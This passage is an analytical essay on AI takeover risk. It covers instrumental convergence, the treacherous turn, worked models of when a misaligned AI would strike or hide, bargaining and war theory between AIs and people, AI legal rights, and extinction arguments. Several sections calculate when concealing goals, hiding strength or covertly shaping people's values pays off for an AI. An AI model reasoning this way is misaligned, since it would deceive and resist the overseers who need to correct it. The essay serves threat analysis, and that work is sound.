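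Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an AI to resist changes to its goals. It only requires the AI to take the means to the goals it has. Suppose an AI wants paperclips on Monday and on Tuesday swaps that goal for one about stamps. On Monday it does what making paperclips requires, and from Tuesday it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has.

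An obvious reply is that the AI on Monday would regard the swap as a disaster. Someone who thinks murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a pill that would turn them into a murderer. Southan, in a reply to critics of the timing argument, allows that an agent who believes an act is wrong might have a reason to avoid changes that would lead it to commit that act. But moral truths aren't among the assumptions of the convergence thesis, so its defenders can't rely on them here.

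A more practical reply, quoted in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that people will plausibly build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values. Such an AI scores every future moment by what it wants now, including moments after its goals might have changed, and adds up the scores. If it wants paperclips now, it gives a low score to a future in which it makes stamps, so it will avoid having its goal changed. The critic thinks we'll probably build AIs like this because humans are roughly like this, current AIs seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't.

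This reply seems good enough for any AI that makes long plans. Southan and colleagues may be right that having changed one's goals isn't irrational, but an AI deciding whether to permit a change has to compare the futures with and without it by some standard. If that standard is the number of paperclips, the future with the change scores lower. The objection does show that goal preservation depends on how people build the AI and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

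### Short-term goals, modest goals and rules

An AI with a short horizon has much less reason to seek control. If it wants only to give a good answer in the next minute, capturing the energy ministry would waste time. Bostrom accepts that an AI that heavily discounts the future might not bother to invest in new technology. He adds that discounting at a steady rate wouldn't stop an AI that had already begun to expand. Such an AI would discount the benefits of launching a probe in a hundred million years by the same factor as the resources needed to launch it.

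A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it appears. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count, then check again in case it had made a mistake. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will keep checking if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. However, if every check has even a small downside by the AI's own standards, another check will eventually not be worth it.

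Rules are harder to assess. Omohundro imagines designers who give an AI a revulsion against modifying itself. He expects the AI to get around this, perhaps by building another agent to do the forbidden computation. A rule against lying might fail in the same way if the AI hired people to lie for it. But this assumes that the AI treats the rule as an obstacle to what it wants. An AI that wants to be honest has no reason to search for loopholes, just as a decent accountant doesn't look for clever ways to embezzle. Nobody can settle by argument alone which kind of AI a given training method would produce.

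### From motives to methods

If the argument succeeds, an AI has a reason to gain influence and remove threats to its plans, but it could do so in many ways. Omohundro lists ways to get what others own, from trade and manipulation to theft, domination and murder. Only some of these methods are violent, and only some need secrecy. Bostrom says we could predict the instrumental goals an AI would pursue, but not the specific actions it would take to achieve them.

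Which method an AI would choose depends on its alternatives. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that claims like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts will support dangerous convergence. For example, robbing a bank would make the chess robot more likely to be able to afford a tutor than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than selling chess lessons would. An action can serve a goal and still be a poor way to serve it, so we need to consider separately what each instrumental goal would mean for people.

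People can switch an AI off, so an AI trying to survive has a reason to mislead, disarm or kill them. But it also needs them to repair its power lines and replace its broken chips. As long as it does, its safest course would be to keep the repair crews and take control of the off switch. Omohundro also expects AIs to spread copies of themselves so that losing any one matters little. An AI with copies in forty countries would have less to fear from any one roboticist, and so less reason to act against that person.

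Of these aims, protecting its goals gives an AI the most reason to mislead people. Developers retrain a system when they dislike what it is trying to do, so an AI that wants to keep an unwelcome goal has a reason to hide it. That reason lasts as long as somebody could change the goal. But an AI that needs partners has a reason to be open, because otherwise they would have no grounds to trust its promises.

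Getting better at thinking involves people less directly. An AI that wants more computers and data could buy them, and Omohundro expects it to gather information through both trade and spying. But an AI that gets better at thinking presumably also gets better at predicting people, which would make them easier to steer or defeat.

An AI would need people less as its technology improved. Without robots, it would have good reason to keep its engineers and miners healthy and cooperative, but it might ask them early on to build machines that do their jobs. Even then, no longer needing people would not in itself give the AI a reason to kill them.

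The desire for resources is the motive most likely to favour removing people eventually. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". They also occupy land and use energy. But as long as human labour is the cheapest way to obtain metal and electricity, an AI does better to employ people than to fight them. Omohundro notes that most resources are in space, so an AI could expand enormously without taking anything from humanity. Whether it would spare people then depends on how much it would lose by doing so and whether it cares about them.

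The bias against chance that Gallow describes applies to all of these. People change their minds, elect new governments and may build a rival AI, and any of this could upset a long-term plan. An AI could make people more predictable by governing them openly, by shaping what they believe, or by killing them.

The argument also applies more strongly to some AIs than to others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this predicts behaviour mainly when near-absolute power is within reach. An AI choosing between a fortune and influence over the energy minister might prefer either, depending on what it wants, and we can't say which gives it more power in general. Control over everything would include both. An AI within reach of such control would be close to no longer needing people to permit its actions or be unaware of them,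 though whether it should act or wait depends on its alternatives, as Carlsmith's analysis of its options shows.

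## Whether to act at once or wait in concealment

An AI with a reason to seek control could still decide not to try, because an attempt might fail and the AI might get most of what it wants without one. If it intends to try, it has to choose when. It could act before it is strong enough, or wait so long that somebody discovers its intentions.

### What the AI would have to weigh

Carlsmith set out this decision in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and developed it in an essay the following year. He compares an AI's best plan for taking over with the best thing it could do instead. The comparison depends on five things:

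- Satisfaction is how good the peaceful option is by the AI's own standards.
- Ambition is how much the AI values what it would have after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- The chance of success is the AI's own estimate, which Carlsmith assumes is reasonably accurate.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

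In the later essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. She might want the money badly and still not try, depending on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to a fugitive, how she feels about stealing, and how much she fears prison.

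Carlsmith assumes that the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth making when

p × (ambition − inhibition) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > satisfaction

This is a harder test than instrumental convergence, which shows only that an AI would gain something from power. Carlsmith admits he left that idea too vague in some of his earlier work. The AI must also be able to stick to its plans, and must care about results far enough ahead to win power and then use it.

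Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover gets past most of these conditions by assuming that a superintelligence could take over very easily and by many routes. It would then have little to fear from failure. If it disliked killing, it could choose a route that avoided it, and even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to make it act.

He thinks this is the only way to make sense of Bostrom's AI that takes over the world to recount its paperclips. Suppose you want to spend the week with your family and also to make one paperclip. If taking over the world to check on the paperclip meant a month away from home, you would probably stay with your family and accept being slightly less sure that you had made it.

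If takeover were that easy, an AI would also gain nothing by waiting, because it would already be certain to win. Hiding makes sense for an AI that probably couldn't win yet but expects its chances to improve.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI whose chances of seizing control don't improve with waiting. At every step, the AI earns a reward r and people shut it down with probability s. It can seize control at any time for a one-off cost C. Seizing control always works and ends the risk of shutdown for good. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. Cooperating for ever is then worth r / (1 − γ(1 − s)), and seizing control at once is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C.

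If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% a step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI should therefore seize control if the cost is below about 49 steps of reward. It should do so immediately or never, because in this model the attempt always succeeds and the cost stays the same, so waiting only gives people more time to shut the AI down. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting lowered the cost or made success more likely, and the argument for patience depends on waiting having one of these effects.

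### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines AI gradually coming to run trains, cars and military robots. When there are accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Then a research group builds a more general AI and tests it in isolation. It behaves well throughout, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

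Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak, to avoid being retrained or switched off, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts pursuing its own goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to King Lear's two elder daughters, who grandly professed their love for him while he still had a kingdom to divide.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*, as an AI gets stronger it becomes able to take by force what it used to get through trade, and to resist operators who want to shut it down or change its goals. An AI might be safe from its operators long before it could defeat an army. It would then have less reason to hide its goals but still have good reason to trade.

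A treacherous turn can happen without a plan to deceive. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere, in the sense that it knew of no better way to achieve its goal. It becomes deceptive only if it thinks of the electrodes before it can get away with using them, and hides the idea until then.

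In Productivity Readers' outline of Bostrom's book, the AI deliberately begins preparing in secret after it has improved itself enough to be strongly superintelligent. An AI that capable might not need to hide for long. The preparation could take a weekend if it lacked only a plan, or many years if it had to wait for people to build robots.

The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that a new AI is safe, a 20% chance that it is misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient enough to pass every test. If the tests catch every careless AI, one that passes has a 12.5% chance of being the patient kind (10 out of the remaining 80). More tests of the same sort will never reduce that figure. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the AI's reasoning. The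 12.5% also depends on the original 10%, which was a guess, and passing the tests doesn't make that guess more accurate.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a faint parallel from a game in which language models draw on a shared resource. In one version where the players had unequal power, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took more than they were supposed to only in the twelfth and final round, while the weaker o4-mini did so in the first or second. But betrayal in the last round doesn't require a long-term plan, because a player that decided one round at a time would also take only what it was supposed to while it had later rounds to protect, and take more when it had none.

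### Yampolskiy's argument for decades of patience

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued for what he calls strategic patience in a 2025 article for IAI. He accepts that a sudden takeover is plausible, but says that people who concentrate on that possibility overlook how much an AI that never aged could gain by waiting.

Over several decades, such an AI could build up resources, knowledge and trust. People would come to rely on it for infrastructure, security and the economy, and eventually for important decisions, because doing so was convenient and made them richer. When it was ready to rule directly, they could put up little resistance. He adds that biologists and economists often treat the ability to delay a reward as a sign of intelligence.

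That last point doesn't help much, because the ability to wait is useful only when waiting brings an advantage. Even an AI that doesn't age can lose by waiting, since people can still shut it down and a rival can still defeat it.

The argument about dependence is much stronger, because an AI's chances could improve while it did nothing but useful work, with no secret factories or stolen weapons for anyone to find. People might come to depend on the AI even if it had no plan, so it would only have to avoid acting too soon.

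### A worked example

Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI and failure is worth 0. Its chance of success is 0.6 if it strikes now and 0.99 if it waits ten years. But each year it waits, it faces an exposure risk, the chance that people discover or replace it or that a rival overtakes it. If any of these happens, it gets 0.

If the exposure risk is 3% a year, the AI has a 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 chance of going ten years without being exposed. Multiplying this by 0.99 gives waiting a value of about 0.73, which is better than striking now. At 10% a year, the chance of going ten years unexposed and the value of waiting are both only about 0.35, so the AI should strike at once. The two plans are equally good at an exposure risk of about 4.9% a year.

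But the AI has options besides acting today or in ten years. Suppose that its chance of failure falls by about 31% each year, from 0.4 today to 0.01 after ten years. Then the value of waiting for different periods is as follows.

| Years of waiting | Chance that a strike succeeds | Value at 3% exposure a year | Value at 10% exposure a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
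| 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 30 | Over 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Even with a 10% yearly risk of exposure, the AI does better to wait a couple of years than to strike immediately. At 3%, its best plan is to wait about five years. Waiting thirty is worse than striking now, although by then the AI would be almost certain to win if nobody had stopped it. Waiting another year helps only if it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than the exposure risk takes away, and a chance of 0.99 can barely rise.

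This is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to wait for decades. Even if victory were certain after fifty years, waiting would beat a 60% chance of winning today only if the risk of exposure averaged about 1% a year or less.

A discount rate has the same effect as more exposure risk. If the AI values a success 2% less for each year of waiting, a success in ten years is worth about 0.82 of a success today. At a 3% exposure risk, the value of waiting ten years drops from 0.73 to just under 0.60, so striking now becomes very slightly better.

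Suppose the AI also has a peaceful option, cooperating indefinitely, that is worth 0.65 to it. Without discounting, striking now is no longer worthwhile at 0.6. At 3% exposure, the AI still does better to wait ten years and then strike, but at 10% it does better to cooperate than to wait that long. If cooperation were worth 0.85, it would beat every entry in the table.

An AI that waits may also benefit from cooperation in the meantime, and can later decide not to attack. A good peaceful option therefore makes an immediate attack less attractive, but it doesn't show people whether their AI is content or waiting to attack, since both kinds could behave identically for years.

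The example also assumes that a failed attack is no worse for the AI than being discovered while hiding. If people would respond to a failed attack by hunting down every copy of the AI, but would only retrain one they found hiding, failure might be worth −1 and discovery 0. Attacking now would then be worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Waiting ten years would be better unless the risk of discovery reached nearly 15% a year. So a cautious AI has more reason to hide than a reckless one with the same goals.

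The value of taking control may also depend on when the AI acts. Carlsmith points out that you might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want one that you had to destroy with nuclear weapons first. If an early attack would wreck much of what the AI wants to control, it has another reason to wait until it can take over without that damage.

An AI's inhibitions could favour either acting at once or waiting. If it hates violence but doesn't mind lying, it will prefer years of pretence to a war. But if it hates lying, it will find the pretence hard to bear and might not be able to keep it up.

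### Reasons to hurry

The exposure risk includes danger from rival AIs as well as from people. If people alone account for 3% a year, a rival that adds another 2% is enough to make striking now slightly better than waiting ten years. If several AIs were hiding, the risk that another might move first could also make each more willing to move early, even if its chances were poor.

An AI could join forces with a rival, but Carlsmith notes that it would probably end up with less power for its own goals if it had to coordinate with AIs that wanted something else. Suppose an ally would guarantee victory in return for half the prize, and the AI values half the prize half as much as the whole. It should accept if its chance of winning alone is 30%, but not if it is 60%, because the alliance is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of the whole prize.

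Replacement may be a greater danger to a hidden AI than discovery. AI companies release new leading models every few months, and they can retire an old one without suspecting it of anything. If there were a 30% chance each year that an upgrade would end the AI's goals, those goals would have less than a 3% chance of surviving a ten-year wait.

However, Bostrom suggests that an AI might not mind its programmers terminating it if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. Waiting is therefore much riskier for an AI whose developers keep changing their methods than for one whose developers keep producing others like it.

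The AI also has to keep to its plan. Carlsmith compares an AI that fails to do so to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Over thirty years of upgrades, an AI's successors would have to inherit the plan as well as the goal, or work it out again. Yampolskiy's ageless AI may be a series of systems rather than a single schemer, and later systems could abandon the original plan.

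An impatient AI, one that cares mainly about the near future, has less reason to wait for better odds, but it also has less reason to seize power at all. In Saklakov's model, an AI that values each step only half as much as the one before wouldn't seize control even if doing so carried no penalty and the risk of shutdown were 50% a step. Impatience would lead an AI to strike early only if it cared enough about the future to want power, but not enough to wait a few years for a better chance of getting it.

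Developers may not keep an AI's aims short-term. *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts an AI that plans from the start to disempower humans, even if it must wait a long time, with one that only wants a high reward in its current training episode. The second seems less dangerous, but the difference shrinks as episodes get longer, and developers may want long episodes to train AIs for long tasks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that an AI with short-term aims is more likely to give up power when it has finished using it. The same paper mentions Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI might find a way to stop and start its internal clock. If it measured delay by that clock, ten years of waiting could count as no delay.

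An AI with vast aims has less reason to hurry than one that wants to finish something on Earth this decade, because a delay takes away a smaller share of what it could achieve. Suppose an AI wants to fill thousands of galaxies with paperclips, and its project will last a billion years at a steady pace. A ten-year delay could mean an enormous number of lost paperclips, but they would be only one part in a hundred million of the total. Raising its chance of success by just one percentage point would gain it about a million times more than the delay loses. Vast aims therefore favour patience, but they don't reduce the risk of exposure, and an AI that is exposed while hiding could lose the whole project.

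### How Yampolskiy might reply

Yampolskiy's best reply would be that the risk of exposure would fall over time. As people came to trust the AI and depend on it, they would be less inclined to investigate it and would have more to lose by switching it off. Suppose the risk starts at 3% a year and halves every five years. The AI would then have about a 79% chance of never being caught, however long it waited, so even waiting fifty years could be better than acting today with a 0.6 chance of success.

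That makes a long wait feasible, but not necessarily the best plan. If its chances of winning rise as the table shows, the AI would still do best to strike after about seven years. Waiting for decades would be best only if its chances also improved slowly. This might happen if victory depended on people forgetting how to run their own power stations, which could take a generation. Slow improvement is less plausible for an AI that improves quickly and can build its own robots.

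The risk of exposure could also rise, because researchers might get better at reading an AI's reasoning and apply the new methods to records from years before. A concealed AI's old work, including mistakes it made when it was less capable, could then expose it.

He could also reply that discovery might not defeat an AI, because a society that can't function without it might leave it running after finding out what it wants. If people acted on only half of such discoveries, a 10% risk of discovery would amount to about a 5% risk of losing everything, which is close to the break-even point for waiting ten years.

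Nobody knows what the real figures would be. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement in the summer of 2026, Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he worried about what people had failed to detect. His worry is fair, because we can infer little about how many AIs people miss from how many they catch. For the same reason, nobody can show that a hidden AI would face a low enough risk to make decades of waiting sensible.

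In the same interview, he said that people don't really know how to predict the future states of a greater mind. If he is right, they can't confidently predict that it would be patient either. He expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to do something to humanity eventually, and calls this "a question of time", but that doesn't settle how long it would wait. His article is more convincing as a warning that twenty quiet years wouldn't prove an AI safe than as a forecast that one would wait that long.

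The argument for patience supports a period of concealment for an AI that has long-term goals and can't yet win reliably. Its chances must be improving fast enough to outweigh the risk of exposure and the discount it places on later success, and it must have no peaceful option that is nearly as good, such as a bargain with people or lawful gain. Under those conditions, hiding for a few years could easily be the best plan, but hiding for decades would require a very low exposure risk and slow progress towards victory. Once the AI's chances stop improving, the argument no longer supports hiding, but it doesn't establish what the AI would do next.

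## War, bargaining and gaining power by lawful means

An AI with its own goals could try to earn what it wants. If it wanted paperclips, it could take a job and spend its wages on them, without attacking anyone or hiding its goal. If that option is good enough, it isn't worth the risk to attack now or to hide its goal and wait.

Matthew Barnett, of the start-up Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, thinks an AI whose goals differ from ours would be more likely to compromise with people than to fight them. A takeover can fail, and even planning one is dangerous because any accomplice might expose the plot. Compromise also lets both sides create wealth through trade instead of destroying it in a war.

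Barnett argues that the abilities that would let a powerful AI win a war easily would also make it rich. Suppose an AI lawfully owns 90% of the world's wealth. If seizing the rest would destroy 6% of all wealth and carry a 5% chance of losing everything, the AI could expect to end up with 0.95 × 94%, or about 89%, of the current total, so it does slightly better to obey the law. If the attempt would destroy only 1% and carry a 1% chance of failure, the AI could expect about 98% and would do better to attack. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds that people can make the peaceful option more attractive, and may have moral reasons to do so.

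Barnett also expects AIs to value the rule of law, because they need a predictable world for their long-term plans and each generation will become obsolete when a better one arrives. If AIs took human property because humans had become weak, they would set a precedent for their successors to do the same to them. One critic objected that a single theft hardly changes a norm, so each AI has a reason to steal before the others do. Barnett replied that ordinary laws deal with lone thieves, whereas dispossessing a whole class of owners takes a collective decision, and the AIs making it would consider that they too will become obsolete.

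This argument is decent for many AIs with similar amounts of power, but much weaker for a single AI with no successors to fear. The many AIs could also adopt a rule that protected old AIs but not humans, much as colonial powers protected property at home while taking land abroad.

Lawful methods can do great harm too. Another critic imagined AIs that persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the sea floor with factories that build more factories, and boil the oceans. Barnett said he would call that violent and unlawful. But an AI that bought every power station at the market price would break no law, and people might still end up without electricity. If the AI planned this and hid the plan from the sellers, its purchases could be part of covert guidance.

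### Rivals that leave each other alone

Animals that could kill each other often don't. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Some people argue from evolutionary biology and game theory that a powerful AI and humanity would probably reach a similar arrangement, or avoid or ignore each other. People could perhaps wipe out jellyfish, but swimming somewhere else is easier, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. More ability wouldn't necessarily change this, since technology that made jellyfish easier to exterminate might also make them easier to avoid.

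People have exterminated many species without meaning to, by farming the land where they lived. Whether the weaker party survives depends a lot on whether the stronger one wants its habitat, and counting pairs of animals that live together peacefully can't tell us what an AI would want. Being useful isn't enough to protect the weaker party either, since people keep hens in battery farms because they are useful.

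People have an advantage over chickens because they can negotiate. We might well pay ants to inspect our pipes if we could explain the job to them, and an AI could explain a job to us.

### Changing people's values in the open

An AI could also openly try to change what people want. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes a hypothetical AI that likes to see red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could feign normal tastes and bet on seizing power later, or it could try to popularize its taste by designing a catchy flag with an X and stripes, making videos and inventing slang. People's tastes in moustaches, music and family size have changed many times without conquest.

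The essay suggests that an AI that is more capable than an ordinary person but can't take over the world does better by seeking power openly. If an AI values influence in proportion to how much it has, shaping 1% of the future is worth ten times as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling all of it. An AI that seeks power openly would also be much easier to notice than one lying in wait.

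But an AI risks more than a person does by being open about what it wants. A blogger who admits to a passion for stripes may lose a few readers. If an AI admitted to the same passion, its developers might remove it when they next retrained the AI. People could also satisfy a wish for stripes without giving up much, but an AI that wanted most of the electricity would be asking them to give up something they use.

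The essay also mentions a less open technique. An AI that talks to billions of people every day could quietly take its own values for granted, or imply that the elite share them. An AI that did this with energy policy would be guiding its users covertly, even if every conversation were on record.

### Why rational rivals still fight

If people and an AI want the same electricity, they have to divide it somehow. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight when war destroys part of what they could have shared. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting.

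Suppose everything in dispute between an AI and people is worth 1, the AI has a 0.7 probability of winning a war and taking all of it, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to people. Both sides would do better than by fighting under any agreement that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 and people the rest.

In general, if the AI's chance of winning a war is p, and the war would do damage a to the AI and h to humans, the possible deals give the AI between p − a and p + h. The width of this range is the total damage, a + h, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

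The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two sides can divide whatever they both want. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to allocate construction contracts.

Now suppose the AI has hidden its strength, and people put its chance of winning at 0.3. They think a war would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to them, so they will offer the AI at most 0.4. The AI knows that fighting is worth 0.6 to it and refuses, so concealment has prevented a deal that would have kept the peace. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by no more than the total value that war would destroy. Here the estimates differ by 0.4, and war would destroy only 0.2.

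The AI could tell people how strong it is, but they would have little reason to believe it because, as Fearon points out, each side in a dispute can gain by misrepresenting its strength. An AI that convinced people it had a 90% chance of winning could get them to concede almost everything.

Proving its strength might not help the AI either. Suppose it does so by breaking into a military network, and people then repair the network, which cuts its chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.5. The possible deals now give it between 0.4 and 0.6, so even the best deal is worth no more to it than the war it could have started without warning.

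An AI therefore has a reason to look strong if it plans to bargain and weak if it plans a surprise attack. If it hides its goals altogether, people won't know there is anyone to bargain with, so they won't offer it anything.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein expects people and AIs to misjudge each other's strength unusually often. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as germs, might have no effect on software.

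This uncertainty wouldn't prevent a deal if both sides were unsure in the same way. But Goldstein thinks that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people will assume AIs can never be more than docile servants. Such people would in effect put their chance of victory at 1 and, in the example, would offer the AI no more than 0.1.

Fearon would say that two perfectly rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. That isn't very reassuring, because people often fall short of perfect rationality.

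### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if both sides know exactly how strong they are, a bargain can fail because one of them is getting stronger. Suppose people and an AI have something worth 1 to divide today and something else worth 1 to divide in ten years. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.9 in ten years. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins a war today keeps everything in both periods.

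Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to people. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.8 of what the two sides divide later, leaving people at most 0.2. Even if the AI let them have everything today, they would get at most 1.2 in total, so they should attack at once.

The AI would much rather avoid this, because war now is worth only 0.5 to it. A deal that gave people 1.4 and the AI 0.6 over the two periods would be better for both. But the AI would have to take less in ten years than it could get by then, and nobody could force it to. This is why Fearon attributes preventive war to the inability to make binding promises, and not to growing power as such.

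Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, as companies train systems on more data with more computing power and use AI to improve AI. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Jumps are worse than gradual growth because they leave less time to adjust the terms of a deal. He adds that people and AIs would probably argue over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may switch it off. Any compromise on either question would change who would win the next dispute.

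A growing AI therefore has a reason to look as if it has stopped growing. If people in the example believed that its chance of winning would stay at 0.3, they would see no need for a preventive war. Hiding its future strength can protect an AI from attack, even though hiding its present strength can lose it a deal.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Armies have stopped at rivers and refrained from using poison gas because each side could recognise the limit and expected the other to respect it. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Data centres may also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people nearby.

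His remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and a published list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. He also suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. That would give both sides a border to respect, but the AIs could build weapons there without being watched.

### Legal rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make peace more attractive. They start with a game where people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently taking away people's power.

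| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side attacks, attacking is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the other side is peaceful, attacking is worth 5,000 and peace is worth 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values.

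Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right to stay switched on would solve the problem either, because the AI would have no reason to trust people to respect that right, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the victim would no longer exist to sue, but they could enforce a deal to exchange computing time for a cancer drug. Such deals benefit both sides, and a war would end them.

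In the table, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000. If trade is worth 100 a year to each side, more than twenty years of trade would outweigh that gain, and peace would be the best response to peace. But attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would have to trust the other to stay peaceful.

The trade would also have to last. If both sides expect people to have nothing worth selling in ten years, the remaining trade is worth only 1,000, and each again has a reason to attack now. Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for much longer because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, so it gains by giving a person five designs for a repair. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people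 can live on, and the AI might get more repairs by giving people's land and energy to robots.

Another objection is that paying AIs makes them stronger. An AI that earns computing power can use it to become more capable, which brings back the problem of shifting power. It could also fund newspapers and political campaigns through companies it secretly owns. And a parliament that grants AIs property rights can repeal them, so an AI might not rely on those rights for long-term plans.

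Still, rights could give an AI a reason to be honest. A company might promise computing time to any AI that admitted having goals its developers hadn't intended. If the AI can't own anything or sue, it has little reason to believe the offer. An enforceable promise might persuade some AIs to admit such goals, though others might falsely claim to have them to collect the reward.

### What is left for a superintelligence

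Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human abilities. He thinks models of conflict would no longer apply to a far stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. Salib and Goldstein also focus on moderately powerful systems, although they think even some superintelligent AIs might gain from trade with people.

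The bargaining model still applies when the AI is almost certain to win a war, but it gives people a very small share. They can get at most their own chance of winning plus what the AI would lose by fighting. If the AI would win with a probability of 0.999 and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.001 of the disputed resources, people can get at most 0.002 of them. That share of the Earth's land would be an area about the size of Italy, while farming alone now uses about a third of all land. The same share of the solar system's resources could be far more than people have ever used.

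Disagreement about strength might be less of a problem with a superintelligence. It could probably judge people's strength well, and it could demonstrate its own without worrying that they would fix the weaknesses it had exploited. But its promises would be even harder to trust, because people would have no way to punish it for breaking them.

People could get better terms if the AI still needed them. If losing its human workers would leave the AI worse off by 0.3 instead of 0.001, people could hold out for up to 0.301. A credible threat to destroy its power stations and chip factories might have a similar effect, at least until the AI had built others that people couldn't reach.

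Bargaining models usually treat each side's wants as fixed, but a superintelligence might be able to change what people want. In the original example, the AI could get at most 0.8 through an honest bargain. If it could get 0.95 by secretly influencing people, it should prefer to do so as long as the effort and the risk of exposure reduce that value by less than 0.15. How well an AI could do this depends on how persuasive it is and how much people depend on it.

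An AI that could win a war while losing almost nothing would gain much less from such secrecy. It would have to concede at most 0.002 in an open bargain, so secret influence could save it no more than that. Avoiding concessions is therefore a stronger motive for covert guidance while people can still fight back.

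## What happens to people once an AI is in control

Suppose an AI with its own goals holds effectively all power over human affairs, and no government can switch it off. What it does next depends on whether it still needs people, whether it cares about them at all, and whether they can still harm it.

### The case for extinction

MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to kill everyone. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the basic reasoning. He limits the argument to an AI that is truly indifferent to people and to all other creatures that can feel.

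Such an AI would have a use for the energy in living things. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. Even a head start of about ten days would help an AI that wants to spread through the universe, because distant galaxies are receding and each delay puts a few more of them permanently out of reach.

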